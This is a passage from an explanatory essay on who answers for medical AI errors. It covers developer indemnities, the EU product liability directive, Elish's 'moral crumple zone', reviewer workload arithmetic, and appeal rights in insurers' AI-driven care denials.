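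The developer's promise to pay doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The clinic has made the error if the software correctly detects eye disease and nobody arranges an appointment, or if staff use the software on a patient outside its authorised age range. The promise is also worth only as much as the company's assets and insurance. While a doctor's mistakes usually affect one patient at a time, one fault in a widely used program could injure hundreds of people.

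Hydari and Muzaffar explain why contracts can only partly transfer this kind of responsibility. In their account, a hospital can buy the work from outside if an AI output is easy to check and responsibility for it is easy to transfer. If checking is hard or the responsibility can't be transferred, they predict that the hospital will keep the evidence, review and sign-off under its own control. A supplier can agree to pay a hospital's damages, but it can't take over a doctor's professional duty to the patient.

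The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help patients who can't find out how a model reached its answer, although they still have to show that the product was probably defective or probably caused the harm.

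### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the nearest human operator for failures of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. She named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

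Critics of having a "human in the loop" make the same charge about medical AI. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the person could have done. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 200 AI-drafted reports in an eight-hour shift, and checking one properly takes five minutes, so the radiologist has time to check only 96. If two of the 200 drafts contain a serious error, about one of those two will go out unchecked on an average day, however careful the radiologist is. Disciplining the radiologist would not prevent this, because the hospital's managers set the workload.

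A lack of information can have the same effect. The doctors who reviewed Utah's prescription renewals had only the information the chatbot had gathered. People can also lack the freedom to disagree. Lee and colleagues describe workplaces outside medicine where a system only made recommendations, but people came to be expected to follow them. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that care coordinators faced a similar expectation, under threat of dismissal.

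The charge fits the insurance cases less well in that the plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth and Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials. In malpractice, too, a hospital often has to pay for its employees' negligence and can be liable for its own failures, such as inadequate staffing. The doctor may still face a damaged reputation, a disciplinary record or years of litigation. Elish's argument therefore explains who gets blamed better than it explains who pays.

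Some critics conclude that the law should stop requiring a human signature that protects nobody. The best reply is that a patient who wants to challenge a decision needs a person to appeal to. Lokken's family could have told a reviewer that he still couldn't walk safely, and a reviewer with the power to extend his stay could have acted on that. The objection makes no difference if nobody has the authority to set the statistical estimate aside. If no named person answers for the decision, the insurer can refer the family to the software's supplier, and the supplier can reply that it only provided a prediction.

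The person who hears a challenge to a decision need not be liable for every error. A law could require the insurer to name a clinician with the authority, time and records to reconsider and reverse the decision, while making the insurer liable for mistakes caused by its software or the workload it set. The clinician would still answer for ignoring evidence they had seen. Lee and colleagues found that workers who have to explain a system's decisions need usable reasons and alternatives to offer, so the insurer would also have to give the clinician more than a predicted date.

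A right to appeal helps only the patients who use it. If 12 per cent of patients appeal their denials, and those wrongly denied are no more likely to appeal than the rest, 88 of every 100 wrongful denials will stand, however fair the appeal process is. Insurers and regulators therefore also need to check a sample of the denials that nobody contests.
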